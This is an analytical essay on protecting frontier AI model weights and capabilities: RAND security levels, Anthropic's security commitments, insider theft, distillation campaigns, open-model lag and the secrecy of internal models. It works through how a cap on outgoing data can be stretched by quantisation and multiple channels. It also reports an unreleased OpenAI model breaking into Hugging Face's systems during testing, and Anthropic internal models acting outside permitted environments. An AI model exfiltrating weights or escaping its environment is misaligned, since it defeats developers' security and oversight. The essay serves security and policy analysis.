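Training a leading model takes enormous computing power, a lot of data and good methods, and the weights contain the result of all three. RAND cites estimates of $78 million to train GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who steals the weights avoids those costs and can run the model with only suitable computers and knowledge of its architecture (how its parts fit together), which they might be able to infer from the weights.

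The thief can also train the model further to remove its refusals. *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (Rescorla, 2026) points out that further training is relatively cheap once a model exists. Using the most capable models requires specialised hardware, which might stop a lone thief but wouldn't stop a government or a large company.

Weights are easier to guard than most of a developer's other secrets, such as a model's architecture, which an engineer can remember and many colleagues need to know. Weights can run to a trillion numbers, too many for anyone to memorise, and most people who use a model never need to see them. RAND therefore recommends interfaces that let staff work with a model without being able to copy its weights.

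### RAND's five security levels

RAND researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. They defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, based on the strongest attacker a developer at each level could probably stop.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Strong sign-in and prompt software updates |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Good industry practice, with weights kept off staff laptops |
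| SL3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders | Few central copies, interfaces that resist copying, and a programme to detect insider threats |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking agencies | Specially secured hardware that protects weights even while the model runs |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Completely isolated networks, physical limits on outgoing data, and purpose-built hardware |

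RAND imagines attackers ranging from one person who spends a few days and up to $1,000 on an attempt to about a thousand specialists who work for years with up to $1 billion.

RAND did not think any developer could reach SL5 in 2024. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a copy of an Anthropic announcement at learn-anthropic.pages.dev, quotes RAND's judgement that such protection is "currently not possible". RAND expected that developers would need new kinds of hardware and help from national security agencies. SL5 is difficult partly because customers expect to use these models at any hour, so a developer can't simply disconnect the computers that hold the weights.

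The levels rest on expert judgement, and RAND reports that its experts sometimes disagreed significantly. The levels are still useful because a claim that weights are "secure" means little unless it specifies the attacker, and developers who use the levels have to specify one.

Developers don't generally announce which security level they have reached. A speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, estimated that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with perhaps a few starting on SL4, but acknowledged that no public information confirmed this.

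### Which attackers Anthropic claims to resist

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) describes a security programme meant to protect the company's more dangerous models from most attackers outside government, including criminal groups, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. A second employee must approve access to weights. Staff can reach the relevant systems only from approved devices, which run only approved software, and the most privileged users must sign in again every hour.

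Anthropic does not claim to stop state programmes that specifically target it, or about ten other groups with state-level resources. It also makes no such claim about "sophisticated insiders", which it defines as people who have lasting access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. Despite the name, the definition is based on access rather than skill, so it covers the employees best placed to steal the weights. The approval rule should make theft harder for them, but Anthropic doesn't claim it would stop them.

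The August Risk Report kept the exclusions for states and sophisticated insiders. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic acknowledged in the report that it could not stop such attackers and said no other leading developer could either. It also expected the problem to get harder. The company is adding computers at suppliers with uneven security, and attackers are improving faster than defences. Stricter customer checks and measures against distillation also make stealing the weights more attractive, because they close off easier ways to get a model's abilities.

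In April, Anthropic made security a company-wide priority because it had concluded that its exposure was growing faster than its defences and that Mythos would attract well-resourced attackers. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that about 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work. The company cut the number of accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data, and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. These changes are sensible, but they also show how much work remained a year after Anthropic adopted its stricter security standard.

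#### The cloud companies

Anthropic's models run on computers owned by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that model weights can be no safer than the companies that host them. Anthropic had promised to resist corporate espionage teams, and the essay argues that it probably could not resist such a team inside one of these companies. Anthropic's deputy security chief responded to the essay.

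The essay presents no evidence that a host has tried to take the weights, and a large cloud company would risk its whole business by doing so. But the essay identifies a gap between what Anthropic promises and what it can control. Encryption that protects weights while a model runs could narrow that gap if the host couldn't bypass it.

#### What outsiders have checked

Outside reviewers have examined some of Anthropic's safety work, but apparently not whether someone could steal its model weights. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, covered a different part of Anthropic's February report. A METR employee also spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. The trust that can request an outside review of the August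 report had not requested one when thezvi wrote about the report.

The public version of the August report lists ten controls on weights but withholds caveats about six of them, without identifying which six. Publishing those caveats could help an attacker, so withholding them is reasonable. An independent tester could provide much better evidence than a list of controls by reading the caveats in private, trying to extract the weights, and publishing only which kinds of attacker the defences stopped.

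### Weaker promises and later dates

Anthropic's security promises have weakened in two ways. First, according to the company's policy history (Anthropic, 2026), a May 2025 footnote edit excluded all sophisticated insiders from its stricter security standard. Until then, the policy had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders whom a state had compromised. Anthropic called the edit minor, but made it in the same month that it first applied the standard to a model.

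The second, larger change came in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Anthropic replaced this with plans it would pursue alone and more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) recommends security roughly equal to SL4 for models that could replace scarce experts in creating new biological weapons, and for models that could automate AI research. Anthropic does not commit to meeting that recommendation unless it is confident that its competitors are doing the same.

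Protecting one company's weights reduces the chance that a thief gets that company's model, whatever its competitors do. Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. This is a fair argument about pausing development, but it is less convincing when applied to security. Still, staff who work under tight restrictions get less done, and a company may fear falling behind.

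Under the new policy, Anthropic publishes goals with target dates. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research centre GovAI, notes that the company explicitly does not treat them as hard commitments. One goal was to build a small prototype of AI development under extreme security, including isolated networks. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) shows that the company moved the first phase's deadline from 15 May to 30 September 2026. Anthropic wanted to put the project's resources into more immediate security work, and said it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years.

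In October, Anthropic reported that it had "broadly achieved" the substance of the goal. It had built prototype environments and listed the controls it would need, but had not focused on physical security to match. This seems a reasonable use of limited staff. Anthropic plans to start running models in isolated environments soon, but it is still some distance from a working system that could withstand an attack by a state.

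In its current roadmap, Anthropic (2026) aims to finish most of a long list of security improvements by 1 July 2027, but it thinks its models could plausibly automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027. If both dates are right, Anthropic could have a model for which it recommends SL4 before it has finished improving its existing defences.

### How a limit on copying helps

Model weights are unusually large, so a developer can slow a thief down by restricting how much data leaves the computers that hold them. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* describes an early version of this control.

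A model with one trillion parameters, each stored in one byte, takes up one terabyte. Copying it at 100 megabits per second takes about 22 hours. If the developer lets only 10 gigabytes leave each day, the same copy takes 100 days, which gives security staff more time to notice the theft.

But the delay helps only if someone notices the theft. The contractors who obtained an Anthropic key in 2026 had access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks, and the company learned of it only from an outsider. A thief can also shorten the delay by storing each parameter in half a byte, which makes the model somewhat worse but cuts the copying time to 50 days. If the thief then finds ten ways to send the data out, each with its own limit, copying takes five days.

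The limit does not protect a second copy stored elsewhere or stop somebody from walking out with a drive. An insider with enough authority could raise it or switch it off. It also doesn't prevent people from using the model through stolen credentials, as happened with Mythos Preview, because using the model doesn't move the weights.

A limit as low as 10 gigabytes would also interfere with normal service. That is roughly 2.5 billion tokens of plain text, and a popular AI service probably sends its users far more than that every day. The developer could set a higher total or give each machine a small allowance, but either choice would make it easier for a patient thief to hide pieces of the model among ordinary answers. Anthropic claims only that its limits make large-scale theft "more time-consuming and detectable", which seems about right.

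### The Google engineer

The best-known prosecution for stealing AI secrets concerned documents about AI chips and supercomputers, not a frontier model's weights. Linwei Ding, a software engineer whom Google hired in 2019, took hundreds of the company's confidential documents, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). Prosecutors identified 105 of them as containing trade secrets. Tucker (2024) reported in *Former Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese firms* that Ding was secretly working with two companies in China at the time.

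According to the 2024 indictment, Ding spent about a year pasting material into a notes application on his work laptop, turning the notes into PDF files and uploading them to a personal account. When Google noticed a later set of uploads in December 2023, Ding told an investigator that he only wanted a record of his own work and signed a statement that he had deleted the files.

Google found the earlier uploads after it learned that Ding had presented himself as the head of a start-up in Beijing. The Wire China (2026) describes him pitching to investors on stage there in November 2023, at an event run by the investment firm MiraclePlus. An intelligence service can keep quiet about stolen secrets, but a thief who wants to build a business from them eventually has to tell people about the business.

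In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. Each theft count carried up to ten years in prison. On 1 September the judge sentenced him to a year less one day, followed by two years of supervision. He must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine, Miller (2026) reports in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. Such a short sentence may not deter someone who hopes to make a fortune from stolen technology.

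A daily limit on outgoing data would not have caught this theft, because a few hundred documents contain very little data. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues argue in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) that know-how is much harder to contain than weights, because it exists in code, documents, conversations and people's memories. It is also valuable. They report that improved methods halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A rival with stolen methods would still have to train its own model, but would need less computing power to do so.

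One recommendation is to divide up knowledge so that few people know everything. This would limit what one employee could take, but would also make it harder for researchers to learn from each other. I think it makes sense for most developers to start with the weights, because strict limits on access to them interfere less with everyday work.

### Has anyone stolen a frontier model?

There appears to be no publicly known theft of the weights of a leading developer's closed frontier model. LLaMA and the Mistral model leaked after their developers gave the files to others, and Ding took documents rather than weights. Anthropic found no sign that the people who misused its contractors' access in 2026 had reached any weights.

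This is decent evidence that no one has stolen such a model and shared it widely. If someone had, thousands of people would have downloaded it, and the developer or outside researchers would probably have recognised it, as they did with LLaMA and Mistral.

The lack of publicly known thefts is weak evidence that no state has quietly stolen a model's weights. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so unusual network traffic may be the only sign of a theft. The thief could then run the model on its own computers without showing anyone its outputs. Developers also exclude state attackers from their security claims, so the public is least likely to hear about the thefts that are hardest for developers to prevent.

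A developer that discovers a theft might not announce it, for fear of losing customers or harming an investigation. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposed that US law treat any unauthorised removal of a covered model's weights as a critical safety incident. If developers had to report such incidents promptly, at least in confidence to the government, a lack of reports would be more reassuring. But developers can report only the thefts they detect, so regulators would also need to know how well each developer can detect them.

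## Copying a capability without the weights

A developer can keep its weights secure and still lose its advantage, because a rival can train its own model on the original model's answers (distillation) or develop the same capability independently. Both routes mattered in 2026, and it is often hard to tell how much each contributed to a particular model.

### How distillation works

The copier sends a strong model a large number of questions, records the answers and trains its own model to give similar ones. The copier doesn't need the strong model's weights, so the two models can differ in size and design. The strong model can also grade the other model's work, and the copier can use the grades in further training. Developers routinely use this method, called distillation, to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. The dispute is about companies that use it to copy a competitor's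 model in breach of the competitor's terms.

Buying a model's answers costs much less than training a leading model. At 2,000 tokens per answer and $25 per million tokens, ten million answers would cost about $500,000. Long programming tasks would cost more. The copier still has to pay for its own training, but it avoids much of the work of producing good examples.

### The 2026 allegations

On 12 February OpenAI told a US House committee that the Chinese company DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American models (Taipei Times, 2026). According to The News, OpenAI said that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect answers for distillation, and that accounts linked to employees had used other companies' services to hide their origin.

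Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the developers allegedly went through resellers that run large networks of fake accounts. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying with ordinary customers' requests. MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release.

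In June, Anthropic made a larger accusation in a letter to two senators. It alleged that operators linked to Alibaba had used about 25,000 fake accounts for 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June (ChinaTechNews' *Alibaba Faces Allegations of Stealing AI Capabilities from Anthropic* (2026)). According to Constantin's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (2026), the operators concentrated on software engineering and on tasks that a model carries out over many steps.

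That is about 26 exchanges per account per day, which an ordinary programmer could easily reach. A cap on each account's requests would therefore do little to prevent the copying. The developer has to recognise that thousands of accounts are working together, for example by noticing that they share payment methods or send variations of the same question.

The US government supported the companies. In a memo dated 23 April, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused foreign entities based mainly in China of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. The day before, a House committee had approved a bill that would create a public list of those responsible and authorise sanctions against them (Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*).

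Of the accused companies, DeepSeek did not immediately respond to Reuters about OpenAI's memo, and Alibaba had not responded to the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, when the paper covered the June letter. The paper quoted Tian Feng, former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who called distillation a common industry technique and the accusation an attempt to "kick away the ladder" (Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*).

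Tian is right that the technique is common, but this doesn't answer the charge about fake accounts. Anthropic says it traced the February campaigns through internet addresses, account data and, in some cases, evidence from other companies. That sounds credible, though outsiders can't easily check it because Anthropic holds the records. Anthropic also gains if governments restrict its competitors. Supporters of open models fear that treating distillation as theft could lead to limits on models built without it, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*.

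### What distillation can transfer

The allegations describe somebody collecting a lot of answers, but not how much those answers improved the copiers' models. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, tested how well this kind of copying works in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). They trained small models on ChatGPT's answers, and human raters at first thought the copies were about as good as ChatGPT. More careful tests showed that the copies had mostly learned ChatGPT's style. The copies improved on tasks that the collected answers covered well and hardly at all on others.

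Copying worked better in later experiments. In January 2025 DeepSeek trained smaller models on about 800,000 examples, most of them produced with its own R1 model. One of these models solved 72.6% of the problems from a US mathematics competition. The same starting model solved 47% when DeepSeek trained it by trial and error, without R1's answers. Distillation can therefore transfer real reasoning skill if the copier starts with a capable model and collects suitable examples.

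By that standard, the 150,000 exchanges attributed to DeepSeek probably made only a modest difference, while the totals for MiniMax and Alibaba were large enough to matter a lot. Kratsios himself argued that copied models only appear to match the originals on selected tests, and he expected companies that depend on copying to struggle as detection improves (Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026)).

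Safeguards are less likely than capabilities to transfer, because someone copying a model wants useful answers and has no reason to collect refusals. Anthropic warns that dangerous capabilities could spread this way without their safeguards.

Restricting access to a model makes it harder to distil. The fake accounts presumably reached only the public Claude models, not Mythos Preview, although the contractors who misused an Anthropic key in April did have access to Mythos Preview. In its June letter, Anthropic warned that copying its public models would help Chinese developers reach the level of Mythos Preview sooner.

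### Independent discovery

Even perfect secrecy doesn't stop other people from having the same idea. In January 1970 James Ellis, at the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, showed that two people could in principle exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a secret key. He had no practical method, but Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the agency, heard about the idea in 1973 and found one, reportedly in a single evening.

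GCHQ kept all this secret for more than two decades, until December 1997. But Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, at Stanford, published the idea of public-key cryptography in November 1976, and the following year three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology announced a method essentially the same as Cocks's. GCHQ's lead on a working method had lasted less than four years, and the agency apparently made little practical use of the discovery in that time.

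OpenAI's lead with GPT-2 was much shorter. In February 2019 it announced the language model but withheld the largest version because of concerns about misuse, such as automated fake news. On 22 August two recent Brown University graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released their own version of the same size, trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. OpenAI released its own largest version on 5 November, after releasing smaller ones in stages.

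The graduates had a big advantage over Diffie and Hellman because OpenAI had published a paper describing the model's design and how it gathered the training data. Leading developers now disclose far less, and two graduates could not afford to train a leading model. Fewer groups can reproduce one today, but they include large companies with strong reasons to try.

### What an announcement gives away

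Announcing that a goal can be reached creates what Bostrom calls an idea hazard, partly because it can change what competitors will fund. Suppose a project costs $100 million and would earn $300 million if it worked. A company that gives it a 20% chance expects to earn $60 million and won't start. If a rival's announcement raises that estimate to 80%, expected earnings rise to $240 million and the project looks worth funding.

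The GCHQ case shows the value and the limits of such knowledge. Ellis's colleagues learned from his proof that a method might exist, and Cocks found one soon after hearing of the proof. But others at the agency had known about the proof for more than three years without finding a method, and the Americans found one without it.

Anthropic revealed that Mythos Preview existed, along with other information useful to competitors. By attributing the model's hacking ability to general skill, it told competitors that they might develop a similar ability by improving what they were already working on. It also published test scores that others could aim for, and prices that roughly indicated what the model cost to run.

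This information was probably of little use to OpenAI, which was already finalising a similar model on the day of the announcement, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks*. It may have helped companies that were further behind. Four months after Mythos Preview, the Chinese developer Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which it had specifically trained to find software flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments (Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026)). Z.ai might well have done this without the information. It was not among the four companies that Anthropic accused of distillation in February and June, but that doesn't prove that it developed the model without copying.

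### How far behind are open-weight models?

Open-weight models show roughly when a capability becomes available to everyone. The usual way to measure how far an open model lags behind closed models is to find the first closed model that scored at least as high on the same test and count the time between the two release dates.

*How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that the open model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on a general index in June 2026, about the same as GPT-5.4 had scored 3.4 months earlier. Claude Fable 5, the best closed model at the time, scored 60. The 3.4 months therefore measures how long ago a closed model reached GLM-5.2's level, not how long open models will take to reach Fable's.

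The research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests into one index of general ability and lists its estimates over time in *Open-weight models*. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a similar index for hacking. AISI gives each model five attempts at each of 70 short hacking tasks and compares the average success rates. It also runs longer attacks on simulated networks. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks, eight of which keep their questions private.

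| Estimate | What it measures | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | 3 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 |

The last two rows suggest that public tests make open models look better than they are. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, and distillation may also help most with familiar kinds of question. Private tests are probably a better guide to how a model will do on new problems.

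The scores are also imprecise. Epoch AI scores Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from April 2026, at 151.6. It scores Google's Gemini 3 Pro, a closed model from five months earlier, at 153.5, but the uncertainty ranges for the two scores overlap heavily. An average over many models is much more reliable than a comparison of two. Even the average counts only from public release, so it excludes any time a developer spent using a model privately.

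Open models can also be much cheaper. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid $15.17 per task for Claude Opus 4.6 and an estimated $6.12 for GLM-5.2. An attacker who waits a few months may therefore be able to afford more attempts.

### Checking Graham's forecast

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. At the time, Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, predicted that other companies would release similarly powerful models in six to 18 months, or between October 2026 and October 2027.

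OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, 16 days after the announcement. AISI names GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview as the two models behind some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it has seen. By late June, an updated GPT-5.5-Cyber outperformed even Mythos 5 on key benchmarks, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). Graham's forecast overestimated how long Anthropic's closest competitor would take to catch up.

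The gap with Mythos Preview was smaller for open-weight models. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and released the weights about two weeks later, after giving selected security partners early access. The release came less than five months after the Mythos announcement. In a test described in *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026), the model built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) acknowledged in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models with similar capabilities "have now arrived".

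Other tests put GLM-5.3 further behind, at about the level of the best closed models from January or February, six to seven months before its August release and before Mythos Preview. The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed only three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once. This was Irregular's best result for an open model, but the leading closed models did better (AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026)). GLM-5.3 seems to have matched Mythos Preview at building exploits but not at carrying out a whole attack.

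### What a temporary lead buys

The value of a lead depends on how quickly fixes reach users. The example below uses invented figures for three products. Defenders find a flaw in each product in week 4, and attackers get a comparable model in week 20, roughly the gap between the Mythos announcement and the GLM-5.3 weights.

| Product | Fix ready | Fix installed | Time to spare |
|---|---|---|---|
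| Web browser | Week 6 | Week 8 | 12 weeks |
| Office server | Week 10 | Week 18 | 2 weeks |
| Hospital device | Week 16 | Week 42 | None (22 weeks late) |

Halving the lead to ten weeks would leave the office server exposed but still protect the browser. Doubling it to 40 weeks would fall slightly short for the hospital device. An extra month helps most with products whose fixes would otherwise arrive just too late. For products whose fixes are slow to be installed, faster installation would help much more than a slightly longer lead.

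How quickly maintainers can fix flaws also matters. If they could fix 300 a week, they would need more than 33 weeks to fix the 10,000 that Glasswing partners found. They would fix only 4,800, fewer than half, in the 16 weeks between the discovery of those flaws and the arrival of the attackers' new model. Better tools for finding flaws would not help until maintainers caught up, so maintainers should start with the most dangerous flaws in the most widely used software.

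Publishing a fix can also show attackers where the flaw is. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports a test of this on Firefox, whose developers publish fixes before the update reaches users. GLM-5.3 produced a working attack on each of six releases, for about $1,000 per release excluding setup. It had up to 48 hours for each release, and its fastest success took 12. Similar attempts on Google Chrome failed. The researchers told Mozilla about a previously unknown flaw that the model had used, and Mozilla fixed it.

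Once attackers have such a model, even a weekly update may leave users exposed for several days. The risk is much greater for the hospital device in the example, because attackers could study the fix from week 20 while the hospital waited until week 42 to install it. Developers can reduce this risk by keeping a fix private until they are ready to ship it. Hospitals could also disconnect vulnerable equipment from the internet in the meantime.

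Defenders keep some of their advantage when an open model catches up. By the time Z.ai released GLM-5.3, Glasswing partners had Mythos 5, which could find flaws that its predecessor might have missed. If developers keep giving defenders early access, each new model will bring another head start of several months. But old flaws that nobody has fixed remain exposed, and a state that had secretly obtained the earlier model would not have had to wait for an open one.

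Some defenders also benefit when a lead ends. Z.ai argued that open-source developers and smaller security teams should have advanced tools too, instead of depending on a few closed-model companies (Baptista and Chen). They could use GLM-5.3 without an application or invitation, but so could criminals, and Fasano and colleagues bypassed its safeguards with simple techniques in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts.

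By 6 October nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3, according to the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, whom Blanco cites. This is only mildly reassuring, because the weights had been available for less than six weeks and investigators often can't tell which model an attacker used.

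## Unreleased models that developers keep for themselves

A developer's staff may use a model for months before its release, and may also use models that the company never releases. This internal deployment includes using models to write code, run experiments and produce training data for other models.

Outsiders can't copy an unreleased model by training another on its answers, and if they don't know it exists, they have less reason to steal it or hurry to catch up. But they also can't check how safely the developer is using it.

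Developers are known to have unreleased models. Anthropic told Axios, in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, that it routinely trains exploratory versions it doesn't intend to release. Developers struggle to hide that an unreleased model is much better than anything on sale. In 2026 the public learned about such models through an accident, a company's own report, staff who talked to reporters, a published result and a security incident.

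### How the public found out

#### An accident

The draft announcement that revealed Claude Mythos in March 2026 was in a publicly searchable store of close to 3,000 unpublished items linked to Anthropic's blog. Nolan reports that the publishing software made uploaded files public unless someone changed a setting. Fortune told Anthropic about the problem on 26 March. The company blamed "human error" and closed the store to the public the same day.

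Anthropic's leaked draft described the model as far ahead of any other in cybersecurity. It announced that training was complete but apparently gave no completion date, so the model's age is unknown. One of the draft's two versions called the model Capybara, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026), so Anthropic had evidently not settled on a name.

The leak did limited damage to Anthropic's plans. Early customers were already testing the model, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) came out 12 days later, on 7 April. The weights and training methods stayed secret. A company that never meant to release a model would have no launch announcement to leak, but it could make similar mistakes. The same store also held plans for a private retreat where European chief executives would try unreleased Claude capabilities, and each such demonstration increases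 the number of people who know about them.

#### A company's own report

Anthropic revealed a model it called Model 2 in its August Risk Report. Staff used it heavily for coding, multi-step tasks and generating data, and the company had no plans to release it. The report covered events up to 15 July and came out on 14 August, so Model 2 had existed for at least 30 days when the report was published.

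*Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on LessWrong, quotes Anthropic's description of Model 2 as "overall slightly more capable" than Mythos 5. Model 2 was 1.5 points ahead on Anthropic's index of general ability, which thezvi equates to about a month of progress. But on a test of how well a model could stand in for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 50.3%. A model can therefore be slightly ahead in general ability but much further ahead in AI research, which is probably the work a developer cares about most.

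The law did not require Anthropic to tell the public any of this. thezvi called Model 2's existence a revelation, so the model had apparently stayed secret despite heavy use inside the company. Anthropic did not fully explain why it had not released the model. thezvi suggests that it might be too specialised to sell, too dangerous, or too useful to competitors.

#### Staff who talk to reporters

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 24 November 2026) draws on accounts from more than two dozen people familiar with the two companies' internal debates. They described unreleased models that were far more powerful than the public ones and very hard to control in internal tests. They said many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely. People were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, or whether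 to train new ones at all.

The models' names, ages and test scores stayed secret. Neither company denied having the models when it replied. OpenAI's spokesperson pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company had delayed training a recent model in order to improve security.

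More than two dozen sources are much better evidence than one or two, although employees worried enough to talk to a reporter may not be typical of their colleagues. The article is good evidence that the companies had stronger models, but "far more powerful" is vague and gives outsiders little idea of how much stronger they were.

Details had also become public in March, when The Decoder relayed reports that OpenAI had finished the main stage of training a model codenamed Spud and that Sam Altman had made promises to staff about it.

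#### A result somebody wants to publish

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He had worked with an unreleased research version of Claude. The proof is more than 250,000 pages long, and Alpöge published millions of lines of code in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check (Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*). Outsiders learned from the announcement that Anthropic had an exceptionally capable model, but they could not use it.

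The hypothesis concerns an infinite set of numbers called zeros, and mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of them behave as it predicts. Anthropic had already given a strong hint on 10 August, when its *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) announced that an unreleased research version of Claude had raised the proven minimum to 67.2%. If the same version later helped prove the whole hypothesis, it had existed for at least 102 days by Alpöge's announcement, though the version that helped may well have been a newer one.

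Someone has to choose to publish a striking result, though. Alpöge called the timing of his announcement "horrible" but said he could not live with waiting any longer, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Researcher Claims to Solve Riemann Problem With Claude* (2026). Mathematicians get credit for a proof by publishing it, but a company can profit from a better training method without telling anyone, and an intelligence agency would have good reason to keep a new software flaw secret. Published results therefore reveal more about a secret model's mathematical ability than about the abilities that worry governments most.

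#### An incident

In July 2026 the public learned that an unreleased OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face's systems during testing. According to a letter from Casar (2026), a member of Congress, to Anthropic's chief executive, an OpenAI team had noticed unauthorised communication by the company's models in late May, but nobody escalated the warning. OpenAI disclosed the failure on 21 July, and by then at least some of the models involved had existed for seven weeks. It published a full technical report on 26 August but kept control of the main model, which it had quarantined.

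OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review its own tests, and it found three incidents. The earliest occurred in April and went unnoticed for about three months. Casar complained that Anthropic had not answered a question about how often its internal models had acted outside their permitted environments in the past year. Anthropic also had not explained which internal systems a compromised model could reach.

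An intrusion into another company has a decent chance of becoming public because the victim has its own records. If a model misbehaves only inside the developer's network, there may be no outside witness.

### Secrets that held

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and announced it about seven months later, on 14 March 2023. In the meantime, more than 50 outside experts tested the model, and Microsoft put a version of it into its Bing chatbot. Bing's users did not get official confirmation that they had been talking to GPT-4 until launch day. Many people expected a GPT-4, and rumours about it spread, some of them wildly wrong, but OpenAI mostly kept the model's test results private until it was ready to publish them.

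This secret was easier to keep than a permanent one because everyone involved knew a launch was coming and only had to wait. OpenAI also had far fewer staff in 2022, and fewer reporters covered it.

We know that OpenAI successfully kept GPT-4 secret only because it later announced the model. If a developer used a model privately and then deleted it, and nobody talked, the model would not appear in any list of exposures. GCHQ's discovery of public-key cryptography would have been missing from a similar list for more than two decades. The five channels above therefore show how secrets come out, but not what share of them do.

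### How many people can know?

A simple formula shows roughly how the number of insiders affects the risk of a leak. Suppose N people know about a model, and each has the same small chance p of leaking it in any month, whatever the others do. The chance that one person stays quiet for a month is 1 − p, so the chance that all of them stay quiet for t months is (1 − p)^(Nt). When p is small, this is very close to e^(−pNt), where e is about 2.718.

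The table uses an invented p of 0.0001, or one in 10,000 each month.

| People who know | Secret after 6 months | After 1 year | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 97% | 94% | 89% |
| 500 | 74% | 55% | 30% |
| 2,000 | 30% | 9% | 1% |

With 2,000 insiders, the secret is more likely than not to have leaked after about three and a half months, whereas with 50 it takes more than 11 years to reach the same odds.

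These results depend heavily on p, the chance that any one person leaks the secret in a given month, which nobody knows. If p were 0.001 instead of 0.0001, 50 people would have a 74% chance of keeping the secret for six months, and 2,000 people would have almost no chance. GPT-4 doesn't settle how high p is, because one kept secret is compatible with a range of values. If 500 people knew about GPT-4 for seven months, the chance that all of them stayed quiet would be about 70% with p at 0.0001 and about 17% with p at 0.0005.

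The formula also assumes that people decide independently, but colleagues share an employer and are often in the same mood. Suppose a developer's staff are equally likely to all be completely loyal or to all have a p of 0.0002. The average p is still 0.0001, but the chance that 2,000 of them keep the secret for six months rises from 30% to about 55%, because half the time nobody would ever leak. A developer can't easily tell which kind of staff it has until something upsets them. The worries that Mills reported could raise p for hundreds of people at once, and one published story may encourage others to talk.

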